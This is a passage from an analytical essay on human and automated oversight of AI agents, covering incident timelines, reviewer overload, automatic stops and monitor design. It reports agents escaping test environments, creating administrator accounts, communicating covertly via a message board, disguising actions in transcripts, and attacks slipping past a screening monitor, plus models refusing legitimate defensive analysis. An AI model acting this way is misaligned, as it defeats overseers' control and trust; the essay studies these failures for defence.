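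Parts of the attack on Hugging Face were fast, but it went largely unseen at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Around May 26, an internal team had already seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

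Even after the alert, OpenAI could not identify the attack from its own records. On July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked for new ones. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. The companies learned that they were investigating the same incident only by comparing their findings, the kind of comparison S9 recommends.

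An incident involving Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for older people, was slower still. An AI agent accessed a Medicare portal on June 18, 2026. Its developer learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the government on September 10. An automatic stop that could act within a second would have been useless during those weeks unless something had triggered it.

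The two kinds of failure therefore need different remedies. An organization facing a fast failure has to respond sooner or slow the failure down. If the problem is that failures go unseen, it gains more from having someone who reads the alerts, passes them to the right people and has permission to act. Describing every AI incident as happening "at machine speed" can lead companies to buy faster tools when nobody is reading their alerts.

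### What follows from the theory

In Woods's theory, adaptive capacity exists before trouble comes. A fast failure leaves no time to build it. A firm losing $10 million a minute can't stop to hire engineers, write a shutdown procedure or decide who may use it, so it can only use what it already has. This would be true even if the rest of the theory were wrong.

During its investigation of the hack, Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, most of which had failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safety rules could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The team switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and says it then finished in hours analysis that would usually take days. Hugging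 Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

When events outpace people, an organization can sometimes slow the events or limit the damage they can do. The theory also seems to imply that faster units must be able to act first, but this follows only if neither is possible. For example, a firm can limit how many orders its software sends per minute. Limited to a hundredth of its average rate on August 1, Knight's software would have made about 40,000 unwanted trades instead of 4 million. A limit that low might have blocked ordinary business, since the software handled about 1 percent of US stock trading, but a higher one would still have helped. A company can also give an AI agent a copy of its data instead of the original, so that a mistake does less harm however fast it happens.

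The Hugging Face case gives only weak support to the idea that machines have to act first. On June 27, people received an alert, investigated it and linked it to a test run while there was still plenty of time to intervene, but they judged that the run could continue. An automatic rule might have stopped it, but a person following the same rule could have too. In response, OpenAI plans to define which kinds of behavior staff must escalate and who may decide to pause or end a run.

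It is also uncertain whether stopping that run would have prevented the attack. On July 5 responders took the affected service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. They resumed the tests two days later, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8. The pause had given responders time, but they still did not realize how the agents were working together.

### The case against automatic stops, and a reply

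An automatic stop is an adaptive unit, so S1 applies to it. It can respond only to conditions its designers thought of, and it may misread the situation. Woods's list of findings from Rayo and colleagues includes automation that overrode a crew's attempts to fix a problem, and false alerts that led crews to do the wrong thing. In the AWS outage, a safeguard took healthy capacity out of service.

A stop may also rely on false information. About 7 percent of the agent transcripts that METR evaluated gave a partly false account of what the agent had done, because the agents had found a way to disguise some of their actions. METR saw this only on a small scale, but a stop that relied on those transcripts could have missed the disguised actions. OpenAI warns that models may attack the controls themselves and recommends using several independent controls.

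Woods notes that when automation monitors other automation, a person still has to monitor the combined system, which is harder to observe. He would prefer software agents that work with people and show them what the agents are about to do.

Someone could accept all this and still favor automatic stops, because a crude stop can work without diagnosing the problem. The five-second pause in 2010 followed a simple rule about prices. A stop at Knight would have needed only a running total and a limit. If it went off by mistake, people could check what had happened and restart trading. The stop would act in the first seconds, when people can do nothing, and leave the diagnosis to them because machines may get it wrong.

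In the example of the corrupted files, where the number doubles every 10 minutes, an automatic stop one minute after the damage begins would limit it to about 11 files, compared with 640 after an hour. If the stop also goes off needlessly once a month and leaves the program idle for an hour each time, the company loses 12 hours of work a year, which may well be worth it.

With 500 such programs, the company would have about 17 needless stops a day, and someone would have to investigate each one. The staff might start restarting programs without checking why they stopped, or disable the stops. If one event stopped all 500 programs at once, as falling prices halted trading in many securities in August 2015, restarting them safely could become the main problem.

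The reply is therefore strongest when the system can stop safely. A firm's order software can sit idle for an hour, though this inconveniences its customers. A ventilator can't, and neither can whatever is keeping an airplane level, as the China Airlines captain found when he switched off the autopilot. Such systems need a gentler automatic response than stopping, such as holding the last safe setting and alerting an operator.

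People also need a plan for using the time a stop gives them. They should know who is responsible for the diagnosis, what must be true before a restart, and how to override the stop if it is wrong. Otherwise they may restart with the fault still there.

### What a stop cannot reverse

Stopping a system prevents further actions but leaves the effects of earlier ones in place. People can undo some of these effects later. After the flash crash, exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. Knight's losses remained after its orders stopped. A customer can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, but nobody can take back a message that thousands of people have read.

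Stolen information is similar. The agents downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face could make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it could not delete a copy of the code from someone else's computer. In this case OpenAI had the copies and could secure them, but a criminal would have had no reason to do so.

Stopping a program may also fail to stop its effects. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 storage areas they had used to communicate. On July 19, agents running on a different model had already found some of what earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The overload at AWS also continued after the original fault ended, because the system's own retries sustained it.

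Safeguards against irreversible harm have to come before the action. A company can require a person's approval before an agent deletes records, sends data outside the company or spends more than a set amount, although this slows the work. According to the SEC, a written rule requiring a second person to check new software could have revealed the server that Knight's technician had missed and prevented the accident.

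## When many demands reach the people overseeing AI at once

A rule that a person must approve risky actions works only if that person has time to think about each one. For people who oversee AI, attention is the capacity that runs out, and companies can add agents much faster than they can add people. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent needed one five-minute human decision a day, the decisions would take 2,500 hours daily, a full eight-hour day for more than 300 people.

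Both numbers in that calculation are assumptions, and the result changes in proportion to them. If each agent needs a person only once every ten days, about 31 people are enough. If the company has 100 people for the job, they have 1.6 minutes a day for each agent.

In the clerk's office, overload appeared as a backlog. An overloaded person approving requests can instead spend only a second on each, which keeps the queue short even though nobody is really checking the requests.

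### Why shared causes matter more than averages

Suppose a team oversees 1,000 AI deployments, such as invoice agents at 1,000 different companies. Each deployment fails on 1 percent of days, and the team can handle 20 failures a day. The table compares independent failures with failures that all come from one shared flaw.

| | Unrelated failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day | 10 | 10 |
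| Most days | 7 to 13 | none |
| Bad days | more than 20, less than once a year | 1,000, about once in 100 days |
| Time to clear a bad day's failures | little more than a day | 50 days |

In both cases the team is busy half the time on average, so a manager who plans from averages would hire the same number of people for each. But with a shared flaw, most customers would wait weeks for help. There is also a 39 percent chance that the flaw shows up again before the team has finished, unless someone removes it in the meantime.

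Real deployments fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* deployments each fail with probability *p* on a given day, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, the standard deviation of the daily total is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

With no correlation, the standard deviation is about 3 failures a day. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to about 10, which is as large as the average. A day with 20 or 30 failures would then no longer be unusual. A correlation this weak would be hard to notice by comparing two deployments, but its effect adds up across almost half a million pairs.

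Problems in separate AI deployments can have the same cause, because thousands of companies build on the same few models. A change to one model can reach every company that uses it on the same day. A shared flaw also makes it harder to get help, since neighboring teams that use the same model are likely to be overloaded at the same time.

The figure of 50 days in the table applies only if each failure needs separate work. When failures have the same cause, people may need to diagnose it only once, and a single correction could end all of them if it can reach the systems that have failed.

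In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update made them crash, and they crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that it affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But a computer that crashed while starting up usually couldn't download the correction. Technicians had to start these computers in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing all 8.5 million computers would take about 2.1 million hours.

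A shared flaw in an AI model would probably be easier to correct, because most models run on the developer's computers and the developer can restore an earlier version for everyone. Each customer would still have to find out what its own agents had done in the meantime, for example whether they had paid some invoices twice and others not at all.

### The alarms at Milford Haven

On July 24, 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's safety regulator, found that the operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. An operator who spent ten seconds on each alarm would have needed 46 minutes.

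According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. The control system also misled them, because it showed a shut valve as open and its screens did not give an overview of the process. The staff kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down.

More operators might not have helped much. In a process plant, one disturbance can set off alarms in every vessel downstream, so hundreds of alarms may call for a single decision. The operators could not easily work out that decision from a list of separate alarms. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, concludes from the accident that a plant should have no more alarms than its control-room operator can effectively monitor. The drawback is that a removed alarm might one day have been the only sign of a problem. But when alarms arrive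 every two or three seconds, operators miss signs anyway, without being able to choose which ones.

### Code review as output grows

AI companies and their customers rarely publish records of how their staff respond to alerts. Software companies do keep detailed records of code review, in which one developer checks another's proposed change (a pull request) before the project accepts it. AI now writes many of these changes, so the records show what people do when AI gives them more to check.

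*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

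The next table combines their growth figures with their percentages to show roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests, but the increase was close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. It looks as if each person had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the extra pull requests got either quick approvals or no human review. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 percent to 84 percent.

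The company's usual measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests the company accepted fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid an earlier change declined slightly. Perhaps much of the lost review had not been catching serious problems, or the AI tools caught them instead. The measures may also be too coarse, since developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem. He and colleagues take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out defects and maintenance costs that their measures miss.

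Overload also doesn't fully explain the change, because late in the period the company deliberately began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The company adopted AI tools enthusiastically and set no limit on spending on them, so other companies may have seen smaller increases in output and less strain on reviewers.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a different pattern. Among pull requests with no traceable use of AI, the share that a person reviewed stayed at about 80 percent from early 2024 onward, but by June 2026 reviewers were writing only 46 percent as many comments per thousand lines of code. For pull requests that used AI, the figure was 36 percent. The fall in both suggests that people were spreading limited attention over more code of every kind, since carelessness about AI's work alone would probably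 not have reduced comments on other code. However, some of the other code may have involved AI that left no trace, and comments may also have fallen because the code was cleaner.

People sometimes give AI's code at least as much attention as a colleague's. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month and found that those labeled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to go from first review to acceptance. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster than people's, but that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments on average. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people had written with AI for open-source projects were closed without any explicit review. The evidence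 that high volume makes review less thorough is therefore stronger than the evidence that people trust AI's code too much.

The technology news site The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. It connects this with Amdahl's law, which describes how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If review takes a fifth of the time needed to produce a change, making everything else instantaneous makes the whole process at most five times faster. After that, managers can get more speed only by reviewing faster, adding reviewers or reviewing less.

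### Approving an agent's requests

A developer using a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, may have to approve many actions in an afternoon, including commands and file edits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. This alone does not show carelessness, because if only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Many of these rejections may be about preference rather than safety, but they show that the same people do object when decisions are larger and less frequent.

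Anthropic also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent among testers who saw the command early in their session and about 5 percent among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

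The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits the idea that repeated demands wear down attention. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker or less careful from the start. The testers may also have been careless because they had no files of their own to lose in the test environment, though they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic had an interest in the results, which it published to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, people would have to be several times more careful in their own work for this kind of approval to catch most dangerous commands.

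Many users have already reduced the demands on their attention. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Each user has a sensible reason for this, as does a hospital unit that hides an empty bed, but the company that relies on those approvals loses a safeguard and may not know it.

### Security reports at curl

Some people have to review AI's work but can't control how much of it they receive. The volunteers and employees who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data, are an example. Perhaps thirty billion copies of curl are in use, in phones, cars, televisions and many other devices, so the maintainers ask outsiders to report security flaws privately. The project began paying for valid reports in 2019. It had confirmed 87 flaws this way and paid more than $100,000 by January 2026, when its founder, Daniel Stenberg,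 announced the end of the payments.

He ended them because people were using AI to write plausible reports of flaws that did not exist. According to LWN, a news site covering Linux and open-source software, he had first asked people submitting reports whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning them did not work well either, because they could open a new account the next day.

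In March the false reports largely stopped because AI had improved, but the maintainers' workload kept growing. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that 15 to 16 percent of reports now described real security flaws, and that many more than before identified ordinary bugs. A real security flaw takes more work than a false report because, after confirming it, the maintainers also have to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish a detailed notice. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by May they were receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was spending almost all his time on them.

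Stenberg informally asked other projects whether they saw the same trend, and people from more than two dozen said yes, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. Outsiders could search all of this software with the same improved tools, so the people best qualified to help curl were likely to have too many reports of their own.

Throughout July 2026, curl accepted security reports only from paying support customers. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing features and other work they had neglected. He thought reports might pile up elsewhere and arrive together in August, but they did not. In his weekly email of August 8, Stenberg (2026) counted seven in the first week.

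Unlike cases in a queue, reports turned away during the pause may never come back, because some reporters may have lost interest or moved on to other software. Any real flaws they had found were still in curl. Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had benefited from the month off, but said it was too early to know. The pause did little harm partly because nothing very serious came up. On September 15 a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and moved their next release forward by two weeks. The researcher could not have used the reporting form in July, when it was closed.

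The relief did not last, and from October 26, 2026, Stenberg and his colleagues required people to report less serious flaws in public because all the key maintainers felt overloaded. He estimates that such flaws account for more than 90 percent of reports. Outsiders can now help assess and fix them, but attackers can also read about them before users have a fixed version. The maintainers accepted that risk so that they could focus their private work on the most serious flaws.

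### Letting AI screen the queue

If people cannot review everything, AI can do a first check and pass on only what looks suspicious. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests a day, and 100 are dangerous. A screening program flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 5 percent of the safe ones. People then review 585 requests instead of 10,000. At five minutes each, the work falls from about 833 hours a day to 49, or from over 100 people to about six.

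This is a large improvement, but the work still grows with the number of agents. With 17 times as many agents and the same screening program, people would again have about 10,000 requests a day. To keep their workload steady, the company would have to reduce the share of safe requests that the program stops, since most of the requests that reach people are safe.

Anthropic's experiment is evidence that screening can also be more accurate than tired people. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic separately analyzed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence because users had chosen which mode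 to work in and an AI model graded the harm. If the grader and the automated check tend to miss the same kind of harm, the 2.4 percent figure would be too low.

#### When the screener makes the same mistakes

Screening is much less effective if the program has the same blind spots as the agents it checks, which could happen if both use the same model or models trained on similar data. The first column of the next table is for a program that stops 90 percent of every kind of dangerous request. The second is for a program that cannot recognize half of the dangerous requests and stops 90 percent of the rest.

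| | No shared blind spot | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests it stops, out of 100 | 90 | 45 |
| Dangerous requests it lets through | 10 | 55 |
| Requests that people have to look at | 585 | 540 |
| Dangerous requests left if a second such program checks the rest | 1 | about 50 |

The shared blind spot lets through more than five times as many dangerous requests, but reviewers would notice only a slightly lighter workload. The last row assumes that the two programs otherwise make their mistakes independently. A second program that shares the first one's blind spot helps as little as extra copies of the invoice checker would.

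People can miss the same dangerous commands that a screening program misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. If the testers' successes had been independent of the program's, they would have caught about 16. Some commands were probably harder for anyone to recognize as dangerous. Having a person review what the automated check let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People who saw only a short list of doubtful requests might do better than these testers, who had to answer every request, but the experiment did not test this.

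Outside testers can find some of the gaps in a screening program. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, designed attacks that got past Anthropic's screening program. After Anthropic strengthened the program, Apollo tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks in this set that the old version missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the old version caught. A team that tests a screening program only with examples from its own model is less likely to find such gaps.

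#### When the screener hands work back

Screening could help most when many failures share a cause. If 1,000 deployments fail because of one flaw, a program that recognizes the connection can show people one problem instead of 1,000 alerts. This kind of grouping would have helped the operators at Milford Haven. The person handling the problem would have time to think, but their decision would apply to all 1,000 deployments, so a mistake could affect every customer instead of one. CrowdStrike's faulty update similarly crashed many customers' computers at once.

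Screening can also fail in a way that returns all the requests to people. Anthropic's automated check is designed to return a session to manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. This is sensible for one session, because a person can resolve what the program cannot. But if a faulty update made the check block ordinary commands everywhere, thousands of sessions would return to manual approval within the same hour, and many of the people receiving the requests would not have reviewed one for months. A company that had reduced its reviewers from 100 to six would receive 10,000 requests a day and have enough staff to review about 580.

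## Measuring how much capacity remains

The company that cut its reviewers from 100 to six could have calculated in advance how many requests six people can handle. Measuring how well a company would cope with a surprise is harder, because a test can include only stresses its planners thought of, even if those stresses surprise the people taking part.

Lessons from one stress may apply to another. A hospital that rehearses for a bus crash learns how quickly it can call in surgeons, which would also matter if a building collapsed, but it learns less about what would happen if its computers failed. A test result is therefore evidence about similar demands, and people have to judge which demands are similar. The theory also risks being circular unless capacity is measured before a failure.

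### Two definitions of the risk of saturation

In 2016 Woods defined the risk of saturation as a contrast between a unit's remaining capacity for maneuver and what it needs for ongoing and upcoming demands. In 2019 he defined it as the inverse of the remaining capacity, given those demands. Applied literally, the two definitions can rank units in opposite orders.

| | Responders free | Responders needed in the next hour | Inverse of the number free | Number needed divided by number free |
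|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10 | 15 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Team B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If risk is calculated as the inverse of remaining capacity, team B's risk is five times team A's. But team A is about to be five people short, while team B has one more person than it needs. The plain inverse misses this because it leaves out demands. Woods probably meant the same thing by both definitions, since the later one also mentions demands.

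The 2016 definition is better for deciding which team needs help, but it depends on a forecast, and surprises make forecasts wrong. If team B turns out to need four responders, its ratio jumps from 0.5 to 2. A manager could calculate the ratio for an ordinary hour, the worst hour on record, and an hour with twice that demand. The inverse needs no forecast, and it shows that team B has little room for a mistake.

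"Contrast" could also mean a difference instead of a ratio. A unit that needs 110 people and has 100 free is ten short, while a unit that needs three and has two free is one short. The first needs more outside help, but the second will leave a larger share of its work undone.

### The stress-strain plot

Woods and John Wreathall suggested in 2008 that researchers could describe an organization the way engineers describe a metal bar. Engineers pull the bar and plot the force on it (stress) against how far it stretches (strain). For an organization, the plot would show the demands on it against how it stretches to meet them.

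Suppose a support team can normally handle up to 80 requests a day. Within that range, every ten extra requests take about two more hours of work. This range is the uniform region of the plot, where the organization stretches evenly as demand grows. It corresponds to base adaptive capacity.

Above 80 requests, the normal way of working would leave some requests unanswered. In this extra region, the team keeps up only because people fill the gaps by working late, borrowing a colleague from another team or postponing their paperwork. At the failure point, perhaps 110 requests, people can no longer fill the gaps and performance collapses. The team might avoid this by reorganizing, for example by answering only urgent requests, which would start a new curve.

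To draw the plot, researchers need a measure of demand, a measure of stretch and observations at many levels of demand, including some beyond the uniform region. They also have to record the extra effort, which people often don't write down. Engineers can find out where a bar fails by breaking fifty identical ones, but researchers can't do this with hospitals because each one is different and changes after every crisis.

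Nobody seems to have drawn the whole curve for a real organization. In *Measuring Workload Weak Resilience Signals at a Rail Control Post*, Siegel and Schraagen (2014) pointed out that the plot explains behavior beyond the uniform region but gives no way to measure it. They looked instead for changes in ordinary work that might indicate changes in the hidden extra capacity.

Researchers observed a Dutch rail control post during two separate weeks while it was being reorganized. For each five-minute period, they measured how much work the controllers had from automated train movements, timetable changes, manual operation of equipment such as track switches, and phone calls. They combined these into an objective measure of workload. The controllers also rated their own workload on a scale, and the researchers recorded variation in heart rate as a check.

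Siegel and Schraagen then compared how much the two workload measures rose when something disrupted the railway. For example, a disruption in March might raise both the measured work and the controllers' ratings by 50 percent. If a similar disruption in June again raises the measured work by 50 percent but doubles the ratings, the same extra work now feels much harder. Siegel and Schraagen call such a change a weak resilience signal. They intend it as a reason to investigate rather than an alarm, because people would soon ignore alarms that went off for every small change.

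They report that the signals at the control post helped reveal obstacles that people could then deal with. This is useful to managers, but the data cover only part of the plot. Two weeks of data from one post can't establish that controllers who find ordinary disruptions harder would also cope worse with a disaster.

### Capacity for maneuver in flight control

Measuring capacity is easier when a machine has a fixed limit. In several papers from 2016 onward, Amir Farjadian, Anuradha Annaswamy, Woods and colleagues expressed capacity for maneuver as a quantity that an autopilot and a pilot could share. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) reports tests of two of the resulting designs with people.

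An actuator is a device that moves part of an aircraft, such as the elevator on the tail. If *u* is the command it is carrying out and *u*ₘₐₓ is the largest command it can carry out, the share of its range still available is

*c* = 1 − |*u*|/*u*ₘₐₓ.

On the China Airlines flight, the autopilot could turn the control wheel up to 22.9 degrees. When it had turned the wheel 7 degrees, *c* was 0.69. At 20 degrees *c* was 0.13, and at 22.9 degrees it was zero.

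If an aircraft has several actuators, Eraslan and colleagues take the smallest value of *c* at each moment, since one saturated actuator may be enough to cause trouble. They square these values, average them over the time after a fault and take the square root. They then divide the result by a desired reserve to get the final score.

The averaging can hide short periods of saturation. An actuator that always has half its range free scores 0.50 before the final division. One that has half its range free 90 percent of the time and none the other 10 percent scores 0.47, although the aircraft might have gone out of control while the actuator was saturated.

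#### Handing control to the pilot

In the first design, the autopilot flies until a fault occurs, and then the pilot takes over. The signal for the handover is a rate of change in remaining capacity that, after some smoothing, differs from its normal average by at least three standard deviations.

Fifteen people, one of them an airline pilot, tried this on a computer with a joystick. They had to keep a ball representing the aircraft's nose inside a moving circle. Fifty seconds into the run, the simulated aircraft suddenly began responding differently and with a delay of 0.2 seconds. A sound signaled the participants to take over, and each did the task with three different alert times. The next table shows their average results, along with a simulation in which the autopilot kept control.

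| Alert | Tracking error | Increase in error after the fault | Capacity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, autopilot alone | 478 | not given | 8.92 |
| Immediately | 354 | 82 | 6.80 |
| After 1.1 seconds, when the capacity signal occurred | 348 | 26 | 7.06 |
| After 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 | 6.84 |

With the capacity-based alert, tracking error was 27 percent lower than with the autopilot alone. It was about the same as with an immediate alert, but it rose much less in the ten seconds after the fault. The scale of the capacity scores is unclear. With the settings that Eraslan and colleagues report, their formula can't produce a score above 4, so the scores are useful only for comparing the conditions.

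The autopilot had the highest capacity score and the worst tracking. Eraslan and colleagues explain that it had capacity left because it failed to use the actuators effectively against the fault. Similarly, a response team may have every member free because it hasn't noticed a failure. Remaining capacity therefore has to be interpreted alongside performance.

The experiment tested the timing of an alarm. The participants did not monitor capacity themselves, because the researchers had calculated the alert time from simulations beforehand. No condition set the alert at a time chosen without reference to capacity, such as two seconds, so the good result at 1.1 seconds might mean that a short delay helps, whatever determines its length.

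Three people, including one pilot, did a second version with a milder fault. The capacity-based alert again gave the lowest average error, but the differences in capacity and smoothness were not significant. Smoothness was also hard to assess because the measure covered only the first ten seconds after the fault, and participants with the late alert took control at about 11 seconds.

#### Letting the pilot supervise

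In the second design, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot decides how much capacity it should hold back. If the autopilot wants to give a command *u* that goes past a chosen boundary *b*, the actuator receives

(*u* + *μb*)/(1 + *μ*)

instead. The pilot chooses *μ*. Suppose the actuator's limit is 3, the boundary is 2.25 and the autopilot wants 2.85. With *μ* at zero it gets 2.85, which leaves 5 percent of the range. With *μ* at 1 it gets 2.55 and keeps 15 percent, and with *μ* at 19 it gets 2.28 and keeps 24 percent. A higher setting leaves more capacity for the next fault, but the aircraft follows its intended path less closely. Eraslan and colleagues call this sacrifice "graceful command degradation".

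Ten people from the first experiment supervised a simulated F-16 fighter. One fault reduced the effectiveness of its control surfaces to 20 percent of normal, and a second reduced it to 15 percent. Participants watched a graph of remaining capacity and used a lever to choose *μ*, from 1 to 20. The simulation gave the autopilot a rough estimate of each fault's severity.

Even without that estimate, the participants' settings produced a capacity score of 1.16, compared with 0.81 to 0.92 for three autopilots working alone. The aircraft also followed its intended path more closely. With the estimate, altitude error increased about 30 percent less after the faults.

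These results support the idea that giving up some precision can preserve the capacity to handle a later fault. They are weaker evidence that a person has to make the choice. During training, the researchers had told participants which settings worked best for single faults, and colored lines on the screen showed how severe each fault was. A program might have chosen equally good settings from the same information. One autopilot did use a fixed *μ*, but its value, 50, was well outside the range available to the participants.

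Eraslan and colleagues describe the work as a first step and call for larger studies with more realistic simulators. An organization would also need a substitute for *u*ₘₐₓ, because a response team, unlike an actuator, can raise its limit by calling in more people.

### Slow recovery as an early warning

When a system's limit is unknown, slower recovery from small disturbances may show that the system is approaching it. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues described early-warning signals that may appear before tipping points in systems as different as ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. Near many tipping points, the forces that return a system to normal weaken, so it recovers more slowly. A new disturbance then often arrives before the effects of the last one have gone, and the fluctuations grow.

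A simple model shows the connection. Suppose a team's backlog is usually near some normal level. Each week a fraction *a* of any deviation from that level remains, and random events add a new deviation with standard deviation *σ*. Over a long period, the standard deviation of the backlog is

*σ*/√(1 − *a*²).

| Share of a deviation left after a week | Weeks to lose 90% of a deviation | Standard deviation of the backlog |
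|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 1.2*σ* |
| 80% | 10.3 | 1.7*σ* |
| 95% | 44.9 | 3.2*σ* |

In this model, *a* is also the correlation between one week's deviation and the next. As *a* approaches 1, researchers should therefore see slower recovery, bigger fluctuations and more similarity from week to week.

Lei Dai and colleagues tested the idea on yeast in 2012. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell and share the resulting sugars, so a population that gets too small can't feed itself and dies out. The researchers diluted the yeast each day, and heavier dilution brought it closer to collapse. As the populations approached the tipping point, they became more vulnerable to disturbances, and their fluctuations grew larger and lasted longer, as the theory predicts.

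Dai and colleagues could control the dilution and repeat the experiment with many similar populations, but a company has only one history and keeps changing its staff and software. Estimating the correlation also requires a lot of data. With 20 weekly observations and a true correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.13, so an apparent rise to 0.9 could easily be chance.

A rise in variance alone can be misleading, because larger disturbances may have caused it. Doubling *σ* in the model doubles the fluctuations but doesn't slow recovery. Slow recovery doesn't necessarily mean that a collapse is near, either. The busiest clerk took days to clear a burst, but that queue had no tipping point at which the work broke down.

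The statistics also give no warning when a sudden shock is about to make a healthy system fail. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers that had been working normally minutes earlier. The online shop with the retries was vulnerable to a lasting outage above about 33 requests a second. At 40, though, it would still recover from small disturbances almost as fast as at 30, so its everyday behavior would hardly reveal the danger.

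Compensation can hide the signals as well, so people should apply these statistics to effort as well as to results.

### A stress test for household robots

A direct way to measure remaining capacity is to increase stress on a system until its performance becomes unacceptable. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) does this for embodied agents (AI systems that control a robot or a simulated body). It proposes measures for three of Woods's four meanings of resilience, including graceful extensibility.

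The test sets stress on a scale from 0 to 1. At each level, it compares five things with minimum standards: how far the agent gets with its task, how many required conditions it meets, how much extra work it needs to recover from disruptions, how steadily it behaves, and how often it breaks safety constraints. Each comparison gives a ratio, which is below 1 if the agent misses the standard. The ratios use the weaker end of the results for each kind of task, to focus on bad runs.

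The agent's margin is the average of its lowest few ratios, minus 1. Its stress capacity is the highest stress level at which the margin is zero or more. Suppose the test averages the two lowest ratios, which are 0.8 for safety and 1.3 for progress. The average is 1.05, so the margin is 0.05 and the agent passes, even though it broke safety constraints 25 percent more often than the standard allows. A second check uses only the worst ratio in each run, but stress capacity does not depend on it.

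Another weakness of the definition is that it doesn't count failures below the highest level an agent passes. An agent that failed at 0.4 but passed at 0.8 would have a stress capacity of 0.8.

The researchers tested ten methods for building agents on 400 simulated household tasks, such as finding objects and carrying them to another room. They introduced problems by changing instructions, objects and physical conditions. The table shows four of the methods.

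| Method | Tasks completed successfully | Recovery cost | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
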